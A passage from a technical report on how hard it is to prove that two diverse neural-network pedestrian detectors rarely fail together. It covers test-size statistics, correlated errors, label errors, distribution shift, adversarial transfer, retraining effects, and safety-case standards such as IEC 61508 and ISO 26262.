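| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

These numbers apply only if the system never fails in the test. A test plan that allows one failure needs 6.6 million inputs instead of 4.6 million.

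The rule is the same whatever counts as a failure. If a failure means both networks miss the same pedestrian, the rule gives a limit on the joint failure probability, p12. Diversity makes a pair more likely to pass the test but doesn't shorten it.

Assuming that the two networks fail independently would greatly reduce the testing needed. The engineer would then only have to show that each network fails on fewer than 1 input in 1,000, and could multiply the two limits to get one in a million. Showing each limit with 99.5 percent confidence, so that both hold with 99 percent confidence, takes about 5,300 inputs, compared with 4.6 million without the assumption.

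### What separate tests prove

Without that assumption, testing each network separately proves only that the two cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. If p1 is 1 in 1,000 and p2 is 1 in 500, p12 can be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000.

Littlewood and colleagues tighten this limit by dividing the inputs into classes. Suppose half of all pedestrians appear by day and half at night. A network with an ordinary camera misses 1 in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. A network with a thermal camera, which has trouble on hot days, misses 1 in 100 by day and 1 in 10,000 at night. Each misses about 1 in 200 overall, so the simple limit on p12 is 1 in 200. But both by day and at night, the better network misses only 1 in 10,000, and the two cannot both miss more than that, so p12 is at most 1 in 10,000.

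Engineers can calculate this limit for neural networks without any assumption about dependence, if they know the failure rates in each class and how common the classes are. In some conditions of the NASA-led experiment, the limit was lower than the product of the two programs' overall failure probabilities. But a limit of one in a million would require at least one network to be that reliable in every class, and engineers would need millions of images from each class to prove it.

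### When a test finds no joint failures

Suppose two networks each fail on 50 of 50,000 test images, and their true joint failure probability is 1 in 100,000, ten times what independence predicts. The test would produce 0.5 joint failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. The table shows what an engineer would conclude from the three most likely results.

| Joint failures seen | Chance | Estimated p12 per 100,000 | 95% upper limit per 100,000 | Correlation | Q statistic |
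|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 | 6.0 | −0.001 | −1 |
| 1 | 30% | 2 | 9.5 | 0.019 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 8% | 4 | 12.6 | 0.039 | 0.95 |
| True values | | 1 | | 0.009 | 0.82 |

The most likely result, no joint failures, makes the networks look more diverse than independent ones. A single joint failure moves Q from its lowest possible value to nearly its highest and makes the measured correlation twice its true value. The only safe conclusion from a test with no joint failures is that the joint failure rate is at most 6 in 100,000, a limit six times the true rate and 60 times the rate that independence predicts.

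### How far a car would have to drive

Gottschalk and colleagues applied the same rule to the claim that an automated car is safer than a human driver. Their most favourable case starts from German traffic statistics, which imply at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, or 25 billion images at one image every 10 metres. They multiply this by 3 for 95 percent confidence, by 10 because people will expect a machine to be safer than themselves, and by 2 because perception is allowed to cause only half of the acceptable risk, which gives 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them at five minutes each and the German minimum wage would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

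They then calculated how much redundancy could save if engineers tested each network separately, on its own set of images.

| System | Labelled images | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the whole system | 1.5 trillion | 15 billion km |
| Two networks, independent failures | 52 million | 520,000 km |
| Two networks, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion | 370 million km |
| Three networks, independent failures | 1.5 million | 15,000 km |
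| Three networks, correlations 0.01 | 5 billion | 50 million km |

A correlation of 0.01 makes the two-network test about 700 times longer than it would be if the networks failed independently. At a correlation of 0.6, separate tests would take about 2.2 trillion images, more than the direct test. That correlation is close to the lowest measured in the study between networks that saw the same images and were not specially trained to make different errors.

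The engineer would also have to show that the correlation is low. For the networks to fail together about as rarely as independent ones would, the correlation must be about as small as each network's own failure probability. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of inputs. If each network fails on 1 input in 1,000, the paper's formula gives about 2.7 million inputs to show with 95 percent confidence that the correlation is below 0.001. Testing directly that the networks fail together on fewer than one input in a million takes 3.0 million. The formula is only approximate when joint failures are this rare, but it shows that measuring the correlation saves little testing.

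The experiments used small classifiers for EMNIST handwritten letters and CIFAR-10 images. The last row of the table follows from the published correlations and error rates.

| | EMNIST, similar pair | EMNIST, diverse pair | CIFAR-10, similar pair | CIFAR-10, diverse pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Average error rate | 8.8% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| Both are wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22% | 26% |

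The networks in a similar pair had the same training data, architecture and method of choosing starting weights, while those in a diverse pair differed in all three. Correlation was lower in the diverse pairs, almost entirely because each network was trained on a separate half of the data. But the diverse pairs failed together at least as often as the similar ones, because their individual networks were less accurate.

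Gottschalk and colleagues also simulated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.24. Training the networks to make different errors lowered it to 0.15, but one of the networks then classified only 17 percent of images correctly. They conclude that the correlations they measured would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

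### Successive video frames are not separate tests

A camera that records 25 frames per second produces 4.6 million frames in 51 hours. But if two networks miss a pedestrian in one frame, they will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, so the frames are not independent. If joint failures come in runs of 25 frames on average, a test of 50,000 frames without a joint failure supports an upper limit on the joint failure rate of about 150 in 100,000, instead of the 6 in 100,000 it would support if the frames were independent.

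Gottschalk and colleagues deal with this by counting one image per 10 metres, which they call an ad hoc assumption. On a straight road, though, the same pedestrian can stay in view for much more than 10 metres. Counting each encounter with a pedestrian as one test would be safer, but a recording would then contain far fewer tests.

The unit also changes the apparent benefit of independence. The 52 million images in the table come from squaring a failure probability per kilometre. Squaring the probability per image instead gives 5.2 million, because two failures then coincide only if they happen within the same 10 metres. An engineer could therefore make the required test look shorter by choosing a smaller unit, even though independence is harder to justify for smaller units.

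*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models correlation between successive tests. It treats two probabilities as unknown, the probability that a test fails and the probability that a test fails when the previous one did. The assessor then doesn't have to treat every frame as independent evidence, but must justify beliefs about both probabilities.

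### The test set may not match the road

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call random testing statistically valid only if each kind of input is exactly as likely in the test as in operation and the method for deciding whether an output is correct is sound. Under these conditions, they consider it feasible to demonstrate failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000.

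Image collections for training and comparing networks rarely meet the condition on inputs, because their creators chose the cities, seasons and scenes. If two detectors fail together only in heavy rain at night, and such scenes are 50 times as common on the road as in the test set, the joint failure rate is also 50 times as high on the road. Adding images with the same mix would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. An engineer can correct it by giving more weight to the images of heavy rain at night, provided someone has identified that condition as relevant and measured how common it is on the road. Even then, as Littlewood and colleagues stress for conventional software, the result holds only for the environment that the test represents, and conditions can change after the test.

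### Wrong labels can outnumber joint failures

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, checked the completeness of four common test sets by having people relabel them and asking expert reviewers to look for objects that the labels left out. The original labels omitted 11.1 percent of visible objects in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and 41.5 percent in KITTI, another driving collection. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that the original annotators had marked to be ignored.

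Many of these objects are tiny or partly hidden, but even among clear cases at least 40 pixels high, the missing labels amount to 3.6 percent of the original number of labels in Cityscapes and 2.4 percent in KITTI. The KITTI figure is equivalent to 24,000 per million, while an engineer might be trying to demonstrate fewer than one joint miss per million. Even the new labels, for which at least 11 people judged each object, omitted 3.8 percent of objects in Cityscapes and 11.6 percent in KITTI.

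A missing label can hide a joint miss. It can also turn a pedestrian whom both detectors found into a shared false alarm.

Wrong labels can also make independent networks look dependent, as a faulty answer key can for language models. Suppose two image classifiers fail independently, each on 1 image in 1,000, so they fail together on 1 in a million. If 1 label in 10,000 is wrong, the measured joint failure rate is about 101 per million, and the measured correlation is 0.09 instead of zero.

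Wrong labels may have affected the EMNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were about them. The correlation was at or near 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident, and about 0.25 for those on which they were most uncertain. Wrong labels would produce this pattern, but so would correctly labelled images that mislead both networks.

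False joint failures are few enough that an engineer can remove most of them with little effort by checking each one by hand. Finding pedestrians whom both the annotators and the networks missed is much harder. Penquitt and colleagues found that automatic methods for detecting label errors work well on artificial errors but poorly on real ones. However, better labels left the ranking of detectors largely unchanged. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between networks, even when they are too poor for estimating how often a chosen pair fails together.

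### If one version might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's method needs no joint test data when one version is simple enough that it might contain no dangerous faults. Their work grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK. That system can shut down the reactor through either its main channel, which has about 100,000 lines of code, or its backup, a much simpler hard-wired circuit.

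Let pA be the probability that the complex version fails on a random input, and pB the probability that the simple version is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one input. If the simple version is perfect, the system never fails. If it is imperfect, they make the pessimistic assumption that it fails whenever the complex one does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Multiplication is valid here because whether a version is imperfect does not depend on the input. A failure of the complex version suggests that the input is hard, but a hard input does not make the simple version any more likely to contain a fault. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two complex versions would be wrong, because both are more likely to fail on hard inputs.

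A misunderstood requirement could still affect both versions, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for common causes. They suggest that plausible values are 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB. The system's failure probability is then at most about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from C. They also describe a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo for an assessor who is uncertain about the probabilities. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent confident that pB is, can be 85 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million inputs. This figure excludes failures from any common causes that the assessor's doubts about pA and pB don't already cover.

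Evidence of perfection, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program meets its specification, replaces the missing joint failure data. No such evidence is available for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like in an image. Known detectors also make errors, so they are not perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to "quasi-perfect" programs, which may fail, but extremely rarely. We would need evidence that a neural network is that reliable, which leads back to the original testing problem.

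A network could still be the complex version. The simple version might brake for any object within stopping distance, a rule that an engineer can specify without having to define "pedestrian". But the claim of perfection would have to cover the sensors as well as the program, and the rule could cause many false alarms.

### Using confidence from before the test

Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with a prior, which describes the assessor's beliefs before the test. A complete prior is hard to justify, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that evidence supports. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those consistent with these beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to automated cars.

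Suppose an assessor wants to claim that p12 is below b, and already believes with probability a that it is no higher than a stricter target, t. After n inputs without a joint failure, the least favourable confidence in the claim is

a(1 − t)ⁿ / (a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ)

When b is one in a million and t is one in 10 million, the number of inputs needed for 95 percent confidence depends heavily on a.

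| Confidence before the test (a) | Inputs without joint failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs slightly more inputs than the 3.0 million of the ordinary rule. One who starts with 95 percent needs no test, because they already have the confidence the test was meant to provide. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise notes that the method could make testing feasible if confidence is already relatively high, but that the tests must use the same version of the software.

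Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend the method to a classifier that can fail by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm. They find that if the assessor must allow for the possibility that a good classifier never makes a particular kind of error, a single error of that kind reduces the least favourable confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. The assessor can avoid this by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of error. Such a minimum is easy to defend for a single pedestrian detector, because leading detectors keep making errors in comparative tests.

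This is harder for joint failures. Suppose the assessor in the table starts with 90 percent confidence and can show that p12 is at least one in a billion. One joint failure then raises the total number of test inputs needed from 0.8 million to about 7.7 million. If p12 could be zero, no test would be long enough after a joint failure.

A belief about p12 thus replaces the missing data, but engineers lack a justified one for two neural networks. A developer might eventually justify one by counting joint failures on the road in many earlier pairs, if the new pair came from the same process. Littlewood and colleagues found that whether individual failures in the test also help depends on how the assessor expresses prior beliefs. If the assessor uses a Dirichlet distribution, a common mathematical form, recording each version's failures leads to exactly the same conclusion as counting only joint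 failures.

### Bounds from possible faults

For conventional software, Littlewood and colleagues also derived a limit on the probability of joint failure from a model of faults. They assume a fixed list of possible faults, each of which makes a program fail on certain inputs and appears in each program independently. A fault causes a joint failure only if both programs contain it. The average joint failure probability is therefore at most a single program's failure probability multiplied by the probability that a program contains the most likely fault. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, the limit is 1 in 20,000.

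An assumption that every individual fault is unlikely replaces the missing data. This assumption is probably false for neural networks, because a gap in shared training data can give every network the same fault. All 66 ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared misclassified some of the same images. If the most likely fault appears in nearly every network, the limit is no better than the failure probability of one network.

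Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, use fault injection to estimate how often a particular pair of programs would fail together. They insert faults into each program and record which inputs then cause failures. This produces many failures to count, but the estimate also depends on how likely each inserted fault is to occur in reality.

Engineers can inject faults into networks too, for example by changing weights at random or removing every example of a wheelchair user from the training data. Random weight changes imitate broken hardware better than learned mistakes. Removing training examples is more realistic and could show whether two architectures react differently to the same gap. But nobody knows how likely each possible gap is in the real data, so these tests can't give the probability that both networks fail together.

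### Tests aimed at rare conditions

Engineers can also concentrate their tests on conditions in which they expect both networks to fail. Suppose such conditions make up 1 in 1,000 inputs. To show that these conditions contribute less than one joint failure per million inputs overall, engineers need only show that both networks fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such inputs. That takes 4,600 images for 99 percent confidence, a thousandth of the number needed for a general test.

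The saving depends on the assumption that joint failures almost never happen in other conditions, and proving that would again take millions of ordinary images. The assumption is hard to defend for neural networks, because engineers don't choose the features a network bases its decisions on and may not foresee where it will fail. Targeted tests are much better at exposing a bad pair. If both networks miss the pedestrian in 50 of 500 images of the rare condition, that condition alone probably causes about 100 joint misses per million images.

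A driving simulator could supply millions of such images with correct labels, and Gottschalk and colleagues consider this promising. The engineer would then have to assume that two networks fail together on simulated images as often as on real ones. The engineer can test this assumption for common failures by comparing the simulated results with real recordings, but the recordings may contain no examples of the rare ones.

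## Does measured diversity survive unfamiliar conditions, attacks and updates?

A diversity score describes a particular pair of networks on a particular set of inputs, so it can stop being valid when either changes. New weather changes the inputs, an attacker chooses them, and an update changes the networks.

Suppose two detectors each miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in clear weather, but never the same pedestrian. In fog, each misses 1 in 100, and they always miss the same ones. The table shows the number of misses per million pedestrians as fog becomes more common.

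| Share of pedestrians in fog | Each detector misses | Both miss | Exactly one misses | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | −0.001 |
| 1% | 1,090 | 100 | 1,980 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 1,900 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 3,700 | 3,000 | 1,400 | 0.81 |

When fog rises from 1 to 10 percent of cases, each detector's miss rate rises by about three-quarters, but joint misses become ten times as common. An engineer can correct for this by reweighting the test results, but only if the tests covered those conditions.

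### Corrupted images

Rosales and colleagues tested image classifiers on four kinds of corruption that were absent from their training data, such as water drops and added lines. Classifiers that were about equally accurate on ordinary images could differ greatly in accuracy on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B7 classified 76 and 75 percent of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 35 and 51 percent of images with added lines. At those accuracies, both must be wrong on at least 14 percent of the images with added lines, however differently they work.

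The researchers also measured how much the answers varied within a group of three networks with different architectures, using an index that is 0 when all members agree. When the group was wrong, the index was 0.51 on ordinary images and 0.67 to 0.77 on corrupted ones. The networks had not changed, and the higher index did not mean better protection, because corruption also made them less accurate. Training networks explicitly to give different predictions did not make them more resilient either.

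A diversity score from familiar data can also understate how much networks differ on other data. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, randomly changes one layer of a trained network and then adjusts the next layer to cancel the effect on a set of familiar inputs. The resulting networks agree on those inputs but can disagree on others. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) predicts how much the internal representations of several vision models will differ. The predictions carried over to other datasets with varying success but became unreliable on severely corrupted images.

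### Does agreement still indicate accuracy?

Earlier research cited in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) found that, on familiar data, two separately trained copies of a network disagree about as often as each is wrong. This fits Jordan's result for tasks with two possible answers. If two networks share half their errors, the number of inputs on which exactly one is wrong equals the number of errors each makes. An engineer could therefore estimate the error rate from how often the networks disagree, without labels.

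Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a related pattern on unfamiliar data when they compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 datasets. On most of these, the networks' accuracy on unfamiliar images, plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones, fell almost perfectly on a straight line after a standard transformation. Agreement between pairs of networks followed nearly the same line. An engineer can therefore find the line from unlabelled images and use it to estimate a network's accuracy in the new conditions from its known accuracy on familiar images.

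For simulated fog, the line for agreement maps 95 percent accuracy on clear images to 88 percent on foggy ones. The line for accuracy, which requires labels, gives 87 percent. The best version of the method had an average error of 1.45 percentage points for fog and 1.32 for snow.

If a detector has only two possible answers, exactly one network is wrong whenever the two disagree, so the engineer can also estimate the joint failure probability, p12. Suppose the method estimates that each detector is wrong on 12 percent of foggy images, and they disagree on 10 percent. Both are then wrong on (12 + 12 − 10)/2, or 7 percent. If both error estimates are 1.5 percentage points too low, the estimate of p12 is also 1.5 points too low, or 15,000 per million. The engineer could therefore use the method to detect that a pair has become much worse, but not to show that the pair fails together less than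 once in a million inputs.

The pattern did not hold on two datasets, microscope images of tissue from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam). Estimates on them were wrong by about 5 percentage points. Agreement did not follow a straight line on these datasets either, so an engineer could at least have seen that the method did not apply.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the method more widely, with 1,444 networks and 29 datasets. The rank correlation between the method's ratings and the networks' accuracy on unfamiliar data was above 0.7 on 20 of the datasets and reached 0.99 on one with artificial corruptions. But it was −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on chest X-rays of ill women, where networks that the method rated higher tended to be less accurate.

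Some of these failures may occur because the networks learned the same shortcut. In one set of training portraits, most blond people were women, and networks tended to label blond men confidently as "not blond". Networks that have learned the same shortcut give the same wrong answers.

### Disagreement as a warning in operation

The same problem limits any alarm based on disagreement. In the fog example, the detectors disagree about 1,980 pedestrians per million when 1 percent of pedestrians are in fog, but only 1,400 when 30 percent are. An engineer monitoring disagreement would see it fall by more than a quarter while joint misses became 30 times as common.

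Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed an alarm of this kind for a single network. It compares the network's main predictions with those of random variants of its last layer. Before deployment, engineers record the largest disagreement in each of many samples of familiar data. In operation, the alarm sounds if the largest disagreement in a new sample is larger than, say, 95 percent of the recorded values. Their proof that the alarm detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones holds only under certain assumptions about the shift.

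With a 95 percent threshold and one check a day, this alarm would sound about 18 times a year even if conditions never changed. It also depends on a whole sample of inputs, so a manufacturer could use it to decide when to investigate, but a car could not use it to decide when to brake.

How engineers create the versions affects how well disagreement between them warns of falling accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied versions made by briefly retraining one large pre-trained model. When the versions differed only in the order or selection of their training data, they kept agreeing on unfamiliar inputs while their accuracy fell. On corrupted images, estimates of accuracy based on their agreement had an average relative error of 36 to 37 percent. Giving each version a different random final layer before retraining reduced this error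 to 15 percent.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can alter an image so that a network processes it incorrectly, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice. The altered image often causes errors in a second network too, even if the attacker had no access to that network. Networks trained on similar data tend to rely on the same visual patterns, including some that people ignore, so a change that disturbs one pattern can affect every network that relies on it.

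The joint failure probability on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to this risk because it averages over the operating profile, whereas an attacker chooses the inputs. An engineer needs the transfer rate, which is how often an attack that misleads one network also misleads the other. If it is 30 percent, 3 in 10 successful attacks on the first detector also defeat the either-of-two rule, even if the pair almost never fails together on ordinary images.

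A low transfer rate is reassuring only if the attacker targets one network. An attacker who knows about both can look for an input change that fools both. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) cites earlier research as showing that diverse ensembles resist attacks, but its own experiments did not test this. Security researchers have defeated published ensemble defences, including some trained for diversity, by adapting the attack to the whole ensemble. Diversity is therefore better regarded as an obstacle to attackers with limited knowledge than as a general defence.

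The solver in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* offers stronger evidence because its result does not depend on the attacker's skill or knowledge. However, the result covers only the images checked and changes up to a set size. Using different sensors can also make an attack harder. A printed pattern that misleads a camera has little effect on the distances a lidar measures, so the attacker may need to change the object's shape as well.

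### Faulty training data

Random labelling mistakes should do less damage to a redundant pair than systematic ones. If annotators overlook 1 in 100 pedestrians at random, the omissions follow no pattern that a network could learn, so both networks will probably still detect most people. A systematic omission, such as a labelling rule that excludes people climbing out of a car, can make both networks miss the same people.

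An attacker who can tamper with the training data could create a systematic fault on purpose. Splitting the data between the networks would not help if the faulty examples were spread throughout, because both networks would learn the same mistake. Separately collected and labelled data would give better protection, since the attacker would have to tamper with both collections.

In 2021 Chan, Gujarati, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied how well ensembles of independently trained networks withstand faulty training data. The index that Rosales and colleagues used on corrupted images also appears in that study. It would be a poor measure of protection against a systematic fault, because it is 0 both when all the networks have learned the same wrong answer and when they all give the right one.

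### Hardware faults and restoration

Networks can also fail after deployment, for instance when a memory fault changes their weights. Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman (2020), in *N-Version Programming for ML Components*, modelled how groups of networks withstand permanent hardware faults. They treated each network as a mixture of a part that is the same in every version and a part that differs. In their calculations for speech recognition, dozens of versions could be much more reliable than one, but the gain depended heavily on the size of the part that differs. They chose this size rather than measuring it, and left open whether engineers could measure it in real networks.

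Another approach is to repair versions while the system is running. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues studied this in their 2025 paper *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*. In their failure model, each network starts healthy, becomes compromised after 1,523 seconds on average, and stops working after another 1,523 seconds. A compromised network still produces output but makes more errors. The system reloads a stopped network in half a second. With periodic restoration, it also reloads a randomly chosen network every 300 seconds.

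The researchers estimated the error rates from three networks that classify German traffic signs. On average, the more accurate network in a pair shared 44 percent of the other's errors. The table shows the calculated probability that the system does not output an error.

| Number of versions | Without periodic restoration | With periodic restoration |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
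| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

The two-version system has an advantage because it may withhold its output when the networks disagree, and this does not count as an error. The three-version figures are also doubtful, because the published reliability is 88.2 percent with one compromised network but 92.7 percent with all three compromised. Extra faults should not make a majority vote more reliable, so the comparison between two and three versions deserves little weight. The gain from restoring a single network does not depend on this part of the model.

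Wen and colleagues also tested a three-version system in a driving simulator, where faults occurred much sooner, after 8 seconds on average. With a restoration every 3 seconds, none of 40 runs ended in a collision, compared with 33 of 40 without periodic restoration. On one route, one of five runs had a collision when restorations were 5 seconds apart, and three of five did at 9 seconds.

These gains are large, but they apply to a limited kind of failure. The researchers simulated both faults and attacks by randomly changing the networks' weights, and reloading a clean copy reverses such changes. Reloading does not correct mistakes learned in training, and an altered road sign that misled the network before would mislead it again.

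### Updates can make versions more alike

Manufacturers improve deployed networks by collecting images the networks got wrong and training on them. If two redundant networks learn from the same images, their remaining errors may overlap more. Suppose two detectors each miss 1,000 pedestrians per million, including 100 that both miss. The manufacturer finds errors by looking for disagreements, so it collects only the pedestrians that one detector missed and the other caught. If retraining removes 90 percent of those misses but none of the shared ones, each detector still misses 190 pedestrians per million, and the shared misses have gone from 10 percent of its errors to about 53 percent.

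| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Each detector misses | 1,000 | 190 |
| Both miss | 100 | 100 |
| Share of one detector's misses that the other also misses | 10% | 53% |

The update has greatly improved each detector without making the pair any safer under the either-of-two rule. An engineer still using the old 10 percent figure would expect 19 joint misses per million, but the actual number is 100.

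Joint misses can even become more common, for example if both detectors learn a systematic labelling mistake from the new images. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by giving each detector different new images, or by updating one detector first and checking the result. But withholding an image from one detector might leave it with a weakness the manufacturer already knows about.

The starting weights used for retraining can also affect diversity. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights but on different data. Some pairs reached closely related solutions, meaning that networks with weights anywhere between the two also worked well. This was more likely with small training steps or more images per step. Such pairs made the same mistakes more often than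 pairs with unrelated solutions. A manufacturer that replaces both versions with retrained copies of the better one could therefore lose diversity, even if each copy learns from different data.

### Diversity across a fleet

A manufacturer usually installs the same software in many cars. If every car carries the same two networks, an input that defeats both can cause failures across the whole fleet, even if the two rarely fail together. Suppose a new style of roadside advertisement makes one pair of networks miss pedestrians standing in front of it. If all 10,000 cars in a city carry that pair, they all have this weakness. Giving half of them a different pair that still detects these pedestrians would reduce the number to 5,000. The second pair may have weaknesses of its own, so the average number of accidents might not fall, but a single cause would affect fewer cars at once.

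Ashmore and colleagues listed monitoring and controlling diversity across a fleet as an open challenge, separate from the independence of models within one system. They noted that a manufacturer may want to release an update gradually to measure its effects. Some cars then run the old networks while others run the new ones, which limits the damage if the update is faulty. But each combination of networks needs its own evidence of safety, so a more varied fleet requires more testing.

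Buying from different suppliers may not provide much diversity either. Li and colleagues, who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, warn that companies often use the same public data or pre-trained models, so their systems could fail at the same time. In small tests on images, errors were strongly correlated between similar kinds of models and mostly weakly correlated between different kinds. Correlations were more widespread among language models from several developers, which the researchers had retrained on the same financial news.

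## What can a safety case claim from diverse networks?

If either of two networks can trigger the brakes, a safety case can claim that the pair misses no more pedestrians than the better network does alone. It cannot yet claim a much lower miss rate just because the networks differ. To support that claim, developers must test the pair together or assume some degree of dependence between their failures, and no standard provides a justified value for it.

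A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a hierarchy in which evidence supports small claims, which together support one main claim about the system.

### The argument as a chain

For two diverse pedestrian detectors, the argument consists of four claims, each of which should follow from the one before.

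| Claim | Evidence it needs | State of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The networks differ | Records of their architectures, training data, sensors and developers | Easy to produce |
| They fail on different inputs | Errors counted on the same labelled images | Valid for the conditions tested |
| They fail together on fewer than one input in a million | A very long joint test, or an accepted measure of dependence | No accepted measure exists |
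| The system meets its target | The voting rule, tests of the voter and an agreed target | Ordinary engineering |

The argument fails at the third claim. A test of 50,000 images with no joint failure is fair evidence for the second claim, but it supports only an upper limit of about 60 joint failures per million. Design records cannot supply the missing evidence. Littlewood and colleagues accept that evidence about the development process, the finished versions and their failures can all raise an assessor's confidence. But the assessor must still work out how much confidence each piece of evidence justifies.

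The target in the fourth claim can sometimes be relaxed. The main protection system of the Sizewell B reactor originally had to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. A later study found that 1 in 1,000 would still leave the plant's risk tolerable, and the UK regulator accepted that figure. There is far less room to relax the target for passenger aircraft, since the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

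A developer can avoid the third claim by claiming only that the pair misses no more pedestrians than its better detector. This holds no matter how strongly the detectors' failures are correlated. The developer still needs evidence that both outputs reach the brakes, and the claim does not cover false alarms.

### The common-cause fraction

Engineers who build redundant hardware face the same gap, and fill it with a common-cause fraction, β (beta). This is the share of one channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel, such as overheating in a shared cabinet. If each channel fails with probability p, then

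P(both fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10 percent, the first term is 100 per million and the second is 0.8 per million, so the joint failure probability is about 1 in 10,000 instead of the 1 in a million that independence would give. When failures are rare and the channels are equally reliable, β nearly equals the failure correlation.

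The fraction also limits how much the pair gains from better channels. If β stays at 10 percent, making each channel ten times more reliable makes the pair about ten times more reliable, compared with 100 times if the channels failed independently.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, includes a method for estimating β. Assessors award points for defences such as physical separation of the channels, different technologies, operating experience, maintenance procedures, staff training and environmental tests. A higher total gives a lower β, from 5 percent down to 0.5 percent for logic units and from 10 percent down to 1 percent for sensors and actuators.

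These values depend heavily on engineering judgement, but engineers can compare them with operating experience. Many plants use similar pumps, valves and relays for decades, and nuclear organisations in several countries pool their records of common-cause failures.

Trained networks have no comparable basis:

- Most of the scored defences address physical causes. Separate cabinets and cables do not help if neither training set contains a pedestrian in a wheelchair.
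- No public collection of records covers joint failures across many deployed pairs of networks, so nobody can check whether a given score goes with a given fraction.
- The fraction depends on the operating profile. Fog can raise it sharply without any change to the networks.
- Manufacturers retrain networks far more often than they redesign valves, and an update that removes mainly separate errors raises the fraction.

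A value borrowed from the hardware scale could be far too low. In the 2021 comparison of ImageNet classifiers, the published figures imply a failure correlation of about 0.37 even for the pair that shared the fewest errors, nearly four times the hardware scale's maximum of 10 percent. Those classifiers failed on about a quarter of all images, so the value may not apply to good pedestrian detectors, but it gives no support for assuming 10 percent or less.

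IEC 61508 restricts the scoring method to hardware. For design faults, including those in software, it relies on the rigour of the development process. Two elements that each meet the requirements for one level of rigour can together count as meeting the next level up, provided they are sufficiently independent. The developer has to justify the independence but doesn't have to state a joint failure probability.

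### Rules for road vehicles and machinery

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar provision. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A developer may split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements, one for each redundant component. Each component must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

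The developer demonstrates independence by analysing dependent failures. The components pass if the analysis finds no shared cause that could violate the original requirement, or if suitable measures control every cause it finds. This works well for a shared power supply, which an analyst can see on a wiring diagram. But no diagram shows a scene missing from both training sets, so when the analysis finds no shared cause, the analyst may simply have overlooked one.

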